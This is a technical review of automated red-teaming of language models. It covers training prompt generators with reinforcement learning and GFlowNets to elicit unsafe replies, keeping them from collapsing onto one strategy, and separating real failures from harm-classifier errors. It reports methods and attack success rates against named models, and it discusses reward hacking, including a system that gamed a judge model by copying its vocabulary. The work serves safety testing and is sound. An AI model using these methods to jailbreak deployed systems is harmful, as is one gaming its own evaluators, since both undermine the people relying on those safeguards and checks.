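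The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more on the 1–5 scale as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only the maximum score, as some papers do.

All the human labels came from the paper's first author, who had also written the guideline. The kappas therefore measure agreement with one person's judgement, and another annotator might have ranked the evaluators differently. The annotator could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. All four judges ran on GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better. None of the eight evaluators had been trained on labels made for this exercise, so the comparison shows the risk of using an existing evaluator but not whether a custom one is better.

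*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers trained a classifier on financial, medical and legal material and general safety data. On medical replies, its F1 score was 86.2%, compared with 81.9% for Llama Guard 3, 62.8% for WildGuard (another ready-made classifier) and 2.0% for OpenAI Moderation. However, language models supplied the labels, and experts checked only the financial ones. Removing the specialised training data lowered the overall F1 score on replies only from 92.7% to 92.0%, so most of the advantage on replies must have come from something else. On prompts, the same change lowered the score by 8 points.

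A team can also adapt an existing model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes how Llama Guard accepts a written policy in its prompt without retraining. Fine-tuning a large model can require few labels. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports that, on HarmBench's validation data, a classifier fine-tuned on 300 examples agreed with human labels better than HarmBench's own classifier did.

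A classifier's size and compute requirements matter because it must score every reply in every round of training a prompt generator. Small classifiers can be competitive with much larger ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters as an alternative to models with 7 to 27 billion. The classifier in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) has only 12.6 million parameters and takes a language model's internal activations as input instead of its text. Its F1 score on one standard dataset was 82.7%, compared with 84.4% and 86.7% for two classifiers with 7 billion parameters.

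The health company could compare its own classifier, Llama Guard with a medical policy, and a judge model with the physicians' criteria on the same held-out labels. With 70 unsafe replies, it could rule out a very bad candidate, such as one that caught only 20. It would need to label more unsafe replies to choose confidently between one that caught 53 and one that caught 58.

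## Training a model to write adversarial prompts

The health company's classifier can score any number of replies, so the company can now search for questions that lead to unsafe ones. It could have a language model write thousands of questions and keep those that draw unsafe replies, as Perez and colleagues did with zero-shot generation. Reinforcement learning instead trains the question-writing model during the search, so that a growing share of its questions succeed.

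### One round of training

In each round, the prompt generator writes a batch of prompts, such as 64 questions from worried parents, and the target model answers them. The harm classifier scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes the generator more likely to write prompts whose answers score high. The target model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next time. Some teams therefore collect several answers per prompt and average the scores.

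The generator can be much smaller than its target. Casper and colleagues used GPT-2-large, which is about half the size of GPT-2-xl and less than 1% of the size of GPT-3.

In a recent experiment by Tava, each training run produced 36,864 prompts, and each prompt needed an answer and a score. A person spending ten seconds on each answer would need about 100 hours to read them all, and every update to the generator would have to wait for that person's scores.

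### A reward for harm and variety

The reward in Casper and colleagues' pipeline has two terms. The first is the classifier's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability. For a classifier with two labels, the logit is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of harm. A probability of 50% gives a logit of 0, 88% gives 2 and 95% gives 3.

The second term uses the cosine distance between the embeddings of the prompts in a batch. This distance is 0 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. One way to combine the two terms is

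reward = *w*₁ × logit + *w*₂ × average distance to the other prompts in the batch,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights that the team chooses.

Suppose a batch contains two copies of a question about fever, each with a logit of 3, and one question about mixing medicines, with a logit of 2. The fever question and the medicine question are 0.8 apart, and the weights are 1 and 3.

| Prompt | Logit | Average distance to the other two | Reward |
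|---|---|---|---|
| Fever question | 3 | (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 | 3 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.2 |
| Fever question again | 3 | (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 | 3 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.2 |
| Medicines question | 2 | (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8 | 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4 |

The fever question scores 3 for harm and the medicines question scores 2. The distance term gives the medicines question a slightly higher total, so training makes it more common. The fever question would have had the higher total if the distance weight were below 2.5.

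The bonus shrinks as the medicines question becomes more common. In a large batch of only these two questions, each earns about 3.7 when 71% of the batch is the fever question. Training would push the generator towards that mixture, whereas without the distance term it would push the generator towards only the fever question.

This works only if each prompt gets its own bonus. If the team gave every prompt the same bonus, the average distance for the whole batch, the fever question would stay one point ahead.

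### From rewards to a changed model

A prompt generator writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The algorithm makes a prompt more likely by raising the probabilities of its tokens. The size of the increase depends on the prompt's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. If the baseline in the example is the batch average of 4.27, the advantage is 0.13 for the medicines question and −0.07 for each fever question.

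Casper and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm in which a second model estimates the baseline. PPO also limits how far the generator can move on the evidence of one batch. For each token, it maximises

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*),

where *A* is the advantage and ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the generator wrote the batch. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a successful prompt started at 10%, raising it above 12% brings no further gain. One lucky answer therefore can't transform the generator. But the limit starts afresh with each batch, so ten batches could raise the same token's probability sixfold.

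A KL penalty limits the total movement. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The generator that does this best would write a prompt *x* with a probability proportional to

π₀(*x*) × *e*^(*R*(*x*)/β),

where π₀(*x*) is the starting model's probability of writing *x* and *R*(*x*) is its reward. Take two prompts that are equally likely at the start and have rewards of 3 and 2. With β = 10, the better prompt ends up only 1.1 times as likely as the other, so training has achieved little. With β = 1 it is 2.7 times as likely, and with β = 0.1 about 22,000 times. A weak penalty can therefore produce mode collapse even if training works perfectly.

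In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) tried several weights for the penalty that keeps the generator close to ordinary text. None gave both varied prompts and a high rate of toxic replies. Perez and colleagues had found the same trade-off with Gopher. The penalty also does not reward the generator for trying new prompts.

### Comparing prompts within a group

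Many newer pipelines use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no second model to estimate the baseline. The generator writes a group of prompts for the same harmful behaviour, and the algorithm compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose the generator writes 16 prompts, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If 4 succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only 1 succeeds, its advantage is 3.87, so rare successes have a strong effect. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

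Groups in which every prompt fails are common early in training. In Tava's experiment, only 39% of groups contained both successes and failures over the first three updates, compared with 89% over the last three. A graded reward such as the logit helps because it can still rank the prompts in a group when all 16 fail.

The calculation also shows how collapse starts. If three of the four successful prompts use one idea and the fourth uses another, training reinforces the first idea three times and the second once, each time with the same advantage of 1.73. The next group will probably contain more prompts that use the first idea, even though it works no better than the second. Once the generator stops writing prompts that use the second idea, rewards can't restore it.

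### What happened with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Casper and colleagues trained two prompt generators against GPT-2-xl in separate runs. The 31% share of toxic output mentioned earlier is the average for the two, up from under 1% without a prompt. The reward came from five classifiers trained to imitate the toxicity classifier that had supplied the training labels. That original classifier measured the share of toxic output, so the rise shows that the attack worked on more than the five used for the reward. The measurement still depends on one automated tool and its 10% threshold.

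The generators mostly wrote about men, women, gay people and the police. The output was more offensive than the prompts and covered more subjects. The comparison with unprompted text probably overstates the effect of training, because even an untrained model's prompt on one of these subjects might lead to more toxic text than no prompt. Ordinary prompts on the same subjects would have been a better baseline.

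Without the distance term, the generator wrote almost nothing but the words "would" and "you", and none of the output was toxic. This is stranger than the usual mode collapse, in which the generator repeats something that works. The classifiers may have given these replies a high score by mistake, or the prompts may have become so alike early on that their rewards no longer differed enough to learn from. Either way, the attack succeeded only with the distance term, so the term did more than add variety.

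GPT-3 gave a similar result. When the researchers removed the distance term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were the same string of politicians' names and headline fragments. With the term, the prompts varied, but nearly all were still about US politics, and many repeated the same accusation in slightly different words. The researchers acknowledge that some mode collapse remained. These comparisons show that collapse can happen without the term, but they involve too few runs to show how often it does.

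### Does a stronger generator still collapse?

GPT-2-large, a 2019 model, often wrote garbled prompts, so its collapse might have been due more to its own weakness than to the method. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) tested much stronger models. Its method, AdvGRPO, uses GRPO to train a prompt generator and can also train the target model to resist it. A judge model, rather than a custom classifier, scores the target's replies for relevance, harm and detail.

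On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, an untrained Qwen2.5-14B model had an attack success rate of 23.3% against GPT-4.1 with a single message. A version retrained to stop refusing requests did no better, at 22.5%, so a willing model is not necessarily a good attacker. After AdvGRPO training, the rate was 79.1%. A separate classifier measured these rates, not the judge model that supplied the reward.

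However, when Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples of the successful prompts, nearly all presented the request in the same way, with only the details changed. The researchers tried two ways to keep the generator's choice of tokens less predictable. The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator for spreading probability over more possible next tokens. They applied it to the first five tokens of each prompt. The second, OPEFO, rebalances the updates so that predictability stays roughly constant.

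| Training | Attack success rate | Self-BLEU (lower means less repetition) | Average embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 83.9% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Entropy bonus | 73.4% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| OPEFO | 83.8% | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus lowered the success rate by ten percentage points, and a bonus one and a half times as large made the prompts incoherent. The smaller bonus improved both measures of variety, but when the researchers read the prompts, they found the same basic approach in new settings. They conclude that a remedy has to reward different strategies, since a generator can vary its words without changing its strategy. They had not tried giving the generator several different sets of instructions, which might be a simple way to widen the search.

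### Tava's three runs

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared trained generators with one another. In November 2026, Tava set out to reproduce their result by measuring how much variety a generator loses compared with its untrained version. The generator was again Qwen2.5-14B, and its target was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that was also trained to resist the attacks. The reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, with no reward for variety.

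After every update, the generator wrote eight prompts for each of 26 harmful behaviours. Tava measured the average cosine distance between prompts for the same behaviour and divided it by the figure for the untrained generator, so a result of 0.75 means that the average distance fell by a quarter. The success rates below are for the first of the eight prompts, tested against the original target model.

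| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retained after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retained after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Success rate before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success rate after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Diversity fell unevenly. It first rose to 1.41 after the first update in run 1 and to 1.66 after the second update in run 2. A team that checked only the first few updates would have concluded that training was increasing diversity. A single check late in training can also mislead, because diversity in run 1 later recovered from 0.66 to 0.83 within two updates before falling again.

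Part of the loss comes from prompt length. The prompts in runs 1 and 3 roughly doubled in length, and longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared prompts of similar length, the generators had kept 71%, 68% and 72% of their diversity, a loss of about 30% instead of nearly 40%. This correction is incomplete because most of the late prompts in two of the runs fell into the longest band, which had no upper limit.

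Tava had planned further rounds but stopped after looking at the results, partly because of the budget. Stopping when diversity is low makes the final figures look somewhat worse than a fixed schedule would. The three runs also used the same 26 behaviours and had no comparison group, so they cannot show whether GRPO, the changing target or some other setting caused the loss of diversity. The very weak KL penalty (a weight of 0.005) may have contributed, although Bullwinkel and colleagues saw narrowing with a weight of 0.1.

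### Rewarding prompts that are new

Casper and colleagues' distance term compares a prompt only with others in the same batch. A generator could therefore write the same 64 varied prompts in every batch and collect the full bonus each time. Hong and colleagues closed this gap by comparing each new prompt with all the prompts the generator had written earlier in training. Their method borrows from curiosity-driven exploration, in which a learning system earns a reward for reaching situations it has not met before. The generator maximises the average of

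harm score − β × (KL penalty) + entropy bonus + novelty in wording + novelty in meaning,

where each bonus has its own weight. Novelty in wording is a low Self-BLEU score against earlier prompts, and novelty in meaning is a low cosine similarity to them. A prompt loses its novelty as the generator repeats it, so even a very successful one becomes less rewarding.

The researchers tested the parts separately on GPT-2. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the distance between embeddings but did not reduce the overlap in wording. Adding the wording reward improved both measures, and all three together gave the most variety without lowering the share of toxic replies. Sampling more randomly from an ordinary generator helped much less. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the novelty rewards also increased the share of toxic replies, probably because successful prompts were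 harder to find and a wider search found more of them.

A generator with only 137 million parameters also found 196 prompts to which Llama 2 gave toxic replies, according to a classifier. Llama 2's developers had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard set of prompts. However, the examples Hong and colleagues print are mostly clumsy refusals of harmless questions, so the true number is probably lower.

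The same experiments included a version of Casper and colleagues' method, which produced less variety than the novelty rewards. This test may be unfair, because Hong and colleagues describe the method as rewarding variety in the target model's replies, whereas the original method rewards variety in the prompts.

Later pipelines differ mainly in which earlier prompts they compare each new prompt with. OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) includes a version of the curiosity method that compares each prompt with those from the last ten batches. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) compares new successes only with earlier successes, so the generator is not penalized for trying a better version of a failed prompt. Comparing only with recent prompts takes less compute, but it lets the generator repeat an idea once the prompts that used it are no longer included in the comparison.

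### Filling a grid

A team can also decide in advance which kinds of prompt it wants. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, with room for one prompt in each of the 100 cells. This is a form of quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind instead of the best overall.

Each iteration starts with a prompt from one cell and picks another cell as the destination. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new category and style, and the software discards the result if its wording is too close to the original. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares that answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the destination cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer goes in the cell. The search visits cells with weak prompts more often.

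The model that rewrites the prompts stays fixed, so it cannot collapse the way a trained generator does. A prompt that works in one cell can become the starting point for another. When Samvelyan and colleagues had the model write every prompt from scratch instead, the search did worse.

After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the grid succeeded against Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures are not comparable with a trained generator's success rate, which includes all its failures, because the grid keeps only the best of about 20 attempts per cell.

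*RainbowPlus* (2025) criticises the original method for keeping only one prompt per cell and for relying on pairwise comparisons, which take a lot of computation. Samvelyan and colleagues chose comparisons because once a prompt has the top score on a fixed scale, no later prompt can beat it, even one that draws a more harmful answer.

For the health company, one side of the grid could list age groups and the other types of error, such as a wrong dose or missing emergency advice. The search would then have to cover newborns separately. The grid would not reveal a type of error that nobody had put on it.

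### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which a generator can achieve by repeating its best prompt. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. If there were only three possible prompts, with rewards of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the generator should produce them 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the time.

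Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used this method to train prompt generators. They minimised the trajectory-balance loss,

(log *Z* + log π(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²,

where π(*x*) is the generator's probability of writing prompt *x*, *R*(*x*) is the reward and *Z* is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then π(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*, which is the intended proportion. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible prompts, so the training procedure has to learn *Z* along the way.

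Writing prompts in exact proportion to their reward is not always useful, because bad prompts vastly outnumber good ones. Suppose a million prompts have a reward of 0.001 and 100 have a reward of 0.9. The bad prompts' rewards add up to 1,000 and the good ones' to 90, so the generator would write a bad prompt 92% of the time. Squaring the rewards changes the totals to 1 and 81, so almost every prompt it writes would be good. But raising the rewards to the tenth power would make a prompt with a reward of 0.6 only about 2% as likely as one with 0.9, and much of the variety would disappear again.

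Lee and colleagues found this setting hard to get right. Their reward also includes the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt. This term is meant to exclude gibberish, but it also strongly favours some grammatical sentences over others. In one of their examples, three grammatical prompts had almost the same harm score, but their log-probabilities were about −26, −83 and −88, so the first had by far the highest total reward.

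They therefore added a second stage. They kept every first-stage prompt that met minimum scores for harm and fluency, then went back to the original model and trained it to imitate them all equally. This took less than 5% of the training time and made the result less sensitive to the settings. The generators found varied prompts that also worked on models they had not been trained against.

In theory, training a GFlowNet is close to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The two methods can have the same ideal generator if the harm score in its formula is the logarithm of the classifier's probability. But PPO learns only from what the generator is currently writing, whereas Lee and colleagues' procedure also samples more randomly and reuses good prompts from earlier in training. The generator can therefore still learn from kinds of prompts it has almost stopped writing.

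### How the remedies compare

*Stable-GFlowNet* changes the loss so that training doesn't have to estimate the normalising constant *Z*. The new loss compares the ratio of two prompts' probabilities with the ratio of their rewards. *Z* is the same for both prompts, so it cancels out. The method ignores pairs with very similar rewards, because a small difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to a prompt whose least likely tokens are too improbable. Using these tokens instead of the probability of the whole prompt excludes gibberish without penalising long sentences.

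The researchers compared several methods by drawing 1,024 prompts from each and testing them on a small Qwen model. They grouped successful prompts with similar embeddings and counted the groups. The figures are averages of three trials, except for the last column, which is calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Attack success rate | Groups of distinct prompts | Successful prompts per group |
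|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | 313 |
| PPO with curiosity rewards | 36.8% | 4 | 94 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 54 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 33 | 21 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 1 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 7 |

The generator trained with PPO had a high success rate, but its successful prompts used only three ideas, each repeated hundreds of times. Jailbreak-R1, a larger generator that its developers had trained on other models, rarely succeeded but almost never repeated an idea. Ranking the two by success rate would favor PPO, even though Jailbreak-R1 found 25 times as many distinct prompts.

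The curiosity rewards did badly in this comparison, unlike in Hong and colleagues' experiments. The comparison used a different generator, target model and classifier, and Hong and colleagues had warned that the weight of the novelty rewards may need adjusting for each task. Their method may need more tuning than it received here.

Less than half of Stable-GFlowNet's advantage over the older GFlowNet comes from the new loss. In a separate test, the old loss found 14 groups with the old fluency rule and 67 with the new one. Switching to the new loss raised this to 108, and ignoring pairs with similar rewards raised it to 121. Two simpler ways of avoiding the estimate of *Z* found 106 and 110 groups, about as many as the new loss. A team with limited time should probably start with the fluency rule. Without a fluency rule, the generator wrote gibberish that the classifier scored as mildly harmful,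 and it found no successful attacks with either loss.

Stable-GFlowNet's lead also shrinks on other models. When the researchers tried the same generators' prompts on Gemma 3, Stable-GFlowNet found 35 groups, compared with 31 each for Rainbow Teaming and Jailbreak-R1, and its count varied by about 10 between trials. They used Llama Guard 3 both to supply the reward and to determine which attacks succeeded, which favours methods trained on its scores.

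Other researchers doubt that a better loss is enough. According to *Active Attacks*, even generators trained for diversity tend to stop exploring once they have found prompts with high rewards. The paper proposes retraining the target model during the search so that the old prompts stop working.

### What embedding distances miss

Nearly all these remedies use embeddings, either to reward variety or to measure it. The average distance between embeddings does not measure how many different ideas a batch contains. Suppose a generator writes two very different prompts eight times each, and the two are 0.8 apart. The average distance between pairs is 0.43. A batch of 16 different prompts, each 0.4 from all the others, scores only 0.40, although it contains eight times as many ideas. Counting groups of similar prompts avoids this problem, but the count depends on how similar two prompts must be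 to share a group. Stable-GFlowNet used a similarity threshold of 0.7, and with a stricter threshold its count rose much faster than those of most other methods.

Embeddings can also fail to separate strategies. Tava sorted successful prompts into seven broad strategies. At the end of run 1, one strategy accounted for 79% of the successes, while in run 3 the most common one accounted for 32% and three others for most of the rest. A team that looked only at the diversity score would have seen little difference, because the runs kept similar shares of their diversity, 0.64 and 0.62. The sorting was automatic and used the same embeddings, so people might have sorted the prompts differently.

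For the health company, finding different failures matters more than finding prompts with distant embeddings. Fifty questions about fifty illnesses would have very different embeddings, but the assistant might fail all of them for one reason, such as leaving out when to seek urgent care. Two fever questions that differ only in the child's age would have similar embeddings, but the assistant might fail them for different reasons, which can also spoil clustering.

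The company could group the unsafe replies by what is wrong with them and have a physician read a few from each group. But it should be careful about using the variety of replies as the reward. Hong and colleagues point out that a generator can earn that reward by repeating prompts, as long as they keep producing different replies.

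## Telling real failures from classifier errors

Suppose the health company has trained its prompt generator, and the classifier now flags 60% of the assistant's replies, up from less than 2% on ordinary questions. The company cannot tell from the scores how much of this rise comes from real failures and how much from reward hacking.

### Why training finds the classifier's mistakes

A test on held-out labels measures how often a harm classifier errs on ordinary replies. Training the prompt generator then changes which replies the classifier has to score, because the generator writes more prompts like those whose replies got high harm scores. A harmless reply with a high score reinforces a prompt as much as a real failure does, so a kind of error that barely affects the test result can account for most of the failures the attack reports.

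*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with five possible outputs. For red-teaming, they can stand for five kinds of reply, each with a true level of harm and a classifier score.

| Kind of reply | Share before optimisation | True harm | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
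| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The classifier's scores are nearly right for replies of kinds A, B and C, which make up 96% of the total, but far too high for kinds D and E. A random test set of 600 replies would contain only about three of kind E.

The simplest way to optimise against this classifier is to draw *n* replies and keep the highest-scoring one. The chance of keeping an E is 1 − 0.995^*n*, which is 0.5% for one draw and 39% for 100 draws. The next table follows from Wahi's numbers.

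| Replies drawn | Average classifier score | Average true harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Choosing the draw that the classifier scores highest out of eight more than doubles the true harm, because it mostly selects C. With 100 draws, the classifier's score rises further, but the true harm falls below its starting level. Wahi gets a similar rise and fall in true harm by shifting probability towards high-scoring outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning.

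In a second version of the example, the classifier overrates A instead, and true harm falls from the start. That error is easier to catch because it would appear in half of any random test set. Some errors do no damage; for example, if a classifier added the same amount to every score, the most harmful reply would still come first.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its labels and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

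*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The peak is at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1). A red team cannot find this point from the classifier's scores, because estimating α and β requires an independent measure of harm.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off in these experiments and had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

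They describe two ways in which the scores come apart. One is random error. If a classifier's score is the true harm plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then selecting a reply that scores *s* points above average gives an expected gain in true harm of

*s* × Var(harm) / (Var(harm) + Var(noise)).

If true harm and classifier error have equal variances, a reply that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points more harmful than the average reply. This random error makes progress in finding harmful replies look twice as large as it is, but it cannot make true harm fall.

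The fall probably happens because the answers go beyond the range of the reward model's training data. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping. Red-teaming is safer than their experiment in one respect. Their training changed the model that wrote the answers, but red-teaming leaves the target model unchanged, so a prompt generator can exploit only classifier errors on responses that some prompt can elicit from that model.

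Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether the true result has to get worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes this requirement and connects reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A broader definition that also covers cases where the true result stays the same is more useful for a red team, because a growing number of false alarms wastes search effort even if the number of real failures doesn't change. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge model's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

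### Three classifiers for false statements

Casper and colleagues attacked GPT-3 using classifiers trained on three sets of labels: those from CommonClaim, those from CREAK, and ChatGPT-3.5's relabelling of the CommonClaim statements. For each set, they trained two prompt generators and averaged the results.

| Labels behind the classifier | Flagged false before the attack | Flagged false under attack | What the attack produced |
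|---|---|---|---|
| CommonClaim (people) | 30% | 74% | Text about US politics |
| CREAK (ready-made) | 61% | 95% | Abuse and descriptions of violence |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 17% | 76% | Violent text or code-like nonsense |

The rise in flagged outputs alone can't show which labels work best. ChatGPT's labels produced the largest rise, 59 percentage points, against 44 for CommonClaim and 34 for CREAK. But Casper and colleagues found that the text from the CREAK and ChatGPT attacks had no apparent tendency to be false, and most of it made no claim that could be true or false.

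CREAK has only two labels, so its classifiers had to label a string of insults either true or false. Casper and colleagues argue that the "neither" label made the CommonClaim classifiers harder to fool. The ChatGPT result casts doubt on this explanation, because the classifiers trained on ChatGPT labels also had a "neither" label and recognised 58% of "neither" statements in validation, compared with 19% for the classifiers trained on human labels.

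The filters in the Explore step may have contributed, because they probably left these classifiers with few examples of abuse or code to learn from. This would affect classifiers trained on the human labels as well as those trained on ChatGPT's. Two runs per classifier are also too few to rule out chance in which prompts each generator ended up producing.

ChatGPT's labels matched the human ones on 54% of the 20,000 statements, while the two people who read each statement agreed with each other only 60.5% of the time. Of the statements that people had labelled false, ChatGPT labelled only about a quarter false and half "neither". The people had definitions and worked examples, whereas ChatGPT got a one-sentence question and an instruction to answer without explaining. These results from a 2023 chatbot are therefore weak evidence of how a current judge model would do with the full instructions.

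Casper and colleagues report no independent human labels for the outputs of any of the three attacks. Their conclusions depend on their own reading of the text and on one automated check, in which the CommonClaim classifier did not rate the printed examples from two of the attacks as false. This is weak evidence that those examples are not false, because the classifier caught only 44% of false statements in validation. The check also favours the third attack, which had trained against the same classifier.

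The evidence that the CREAK and ChatGPT classifiers failed is still convincing, because readers can see from the samples that a fragment of code is not a false claim. The success of the CommonClaim attack is much less certain. The researchers describe its outputs as related to political misinformation, but text on that subject can be true, false or neither. Most of the ten printed examples are garbled or incomplete, and under the labelling instructions ungrammatical sentences count as "neither".

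The classifiers' training data also contained almost no politics. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifiers had generalised well from other falsehoods to political ones. But the same pattern would also be expected if the generator had moved to a subject on which the classifiers were unreliable. The only statement labelled false that mentioned Barack Obama claimed that he was the current president, so the classifiers might have learned to treat his name as a sign of falsehood.

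The size of the real effect depends on the classifier's precision, which nobody measured. If 80% of the flagged outputs were false, the attack produced falsehoods at least 59% of the time. If only a third were, flagged falsehoods made up 25% of all outputs, hardly more than the 22% that people had found before the attack. To measure the precision, two people could each have labelled 200 outputs from every attack, shuffled so that they didn't know which attack had produced which. That would have required 1,200 labels, compared with the 40,000 already collected for CommonClaim.

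### What people found in flagged attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, released in March 2026 and later presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, provides human labels for attack outputs on a much larger scale. The researchers tested 100 harmful requests from HarmBench on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five attacks. The simplest attack just repeats the plain request. GCG-REINFORCE uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 slightly different attempts at each request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful.

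An automated judge called StrongREJECT scored all the outputs, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. The scale ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless decisions.

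People judged 1,437 of the outputs harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%). The paper prints these percentages the other way round, which must be a mistake, since it also reports that higher harm scores were rarer. StrongREJECT's precision in this sample was therefore 22%. It would be different for another mixture of attacks and models, since the researchers did not label the same number of outputs from each.

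They then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the outputs, chosen so that half were harmful and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly higher, given as 57% in one part of the paper and 53% in another. Accuracy also varied with the target model. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

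A Best-of-N search can accumulate false alarms even without any training. Suppose a model safely refuses every request, and a judge wrongly flags one refusal in a thousand. After 10,000 attempts, the judge will almost certainly have flagged at least one, and the usual rule counts the attack as a success if any attempt is flagged. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce a false success 63% of the time.

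The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each attack success rate by the judge's precision. They show the corrected rates in charts, not as a list of figures. In the case they highlight, Best-of-N went from the highest success rate to the lowest. They also calculate how much more confidence a team gains from several flagged replies to the same request. If each has a probability *p* of being harmful, the probability that at least one of *K* is harmful is

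1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* = 22%, the formula gives 22% for one flagged reply, 71% for five and 92% for ten. It assumes that the judge's errors are independent, but ten replies to the same request may all contain the phrase that caused the judge's error, in which case the tenth adds almost no information.

Human ratings of harm did not clearly increase with more optimisation steps. This could mean that the attacks were mostly exploiting the judge, but the researchers suggest that they may instead stop a model from refusing without making its answers more harmful. StrongREJECT had already removed most refusals from the sample, so a drop in refusals would hardly show.

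The "coin flip" also applies only to outputs that one judge had already flagged. Suppose an attack produces 9,000 obvious refusals and 1,000 doubtful replies. A judge that classifies all the refusals and half of the doubtful replies correctly is 95% accurate overall, but would look no better than chance if tested only on the doubtful replies. The low accuracies are therefore a reason for caution about second opinions on flagged outputs, but they don't measure how often judges err in general.

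The correction can only lower an attack success rate, because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT had marked as safe. If StrongREJECT missed many real failures, the true rate could be higher than the corrected rate, or even the original one.

Human labelers judged whether the model appeared to comply, so code that would not run could still count as harmful. If the researchers had required working instructions for a harmful label, the precision would probably have been below 22%. Judging answers by compliance would not suit the health company, because a dangerous answer to an innocent question would score as harmless.

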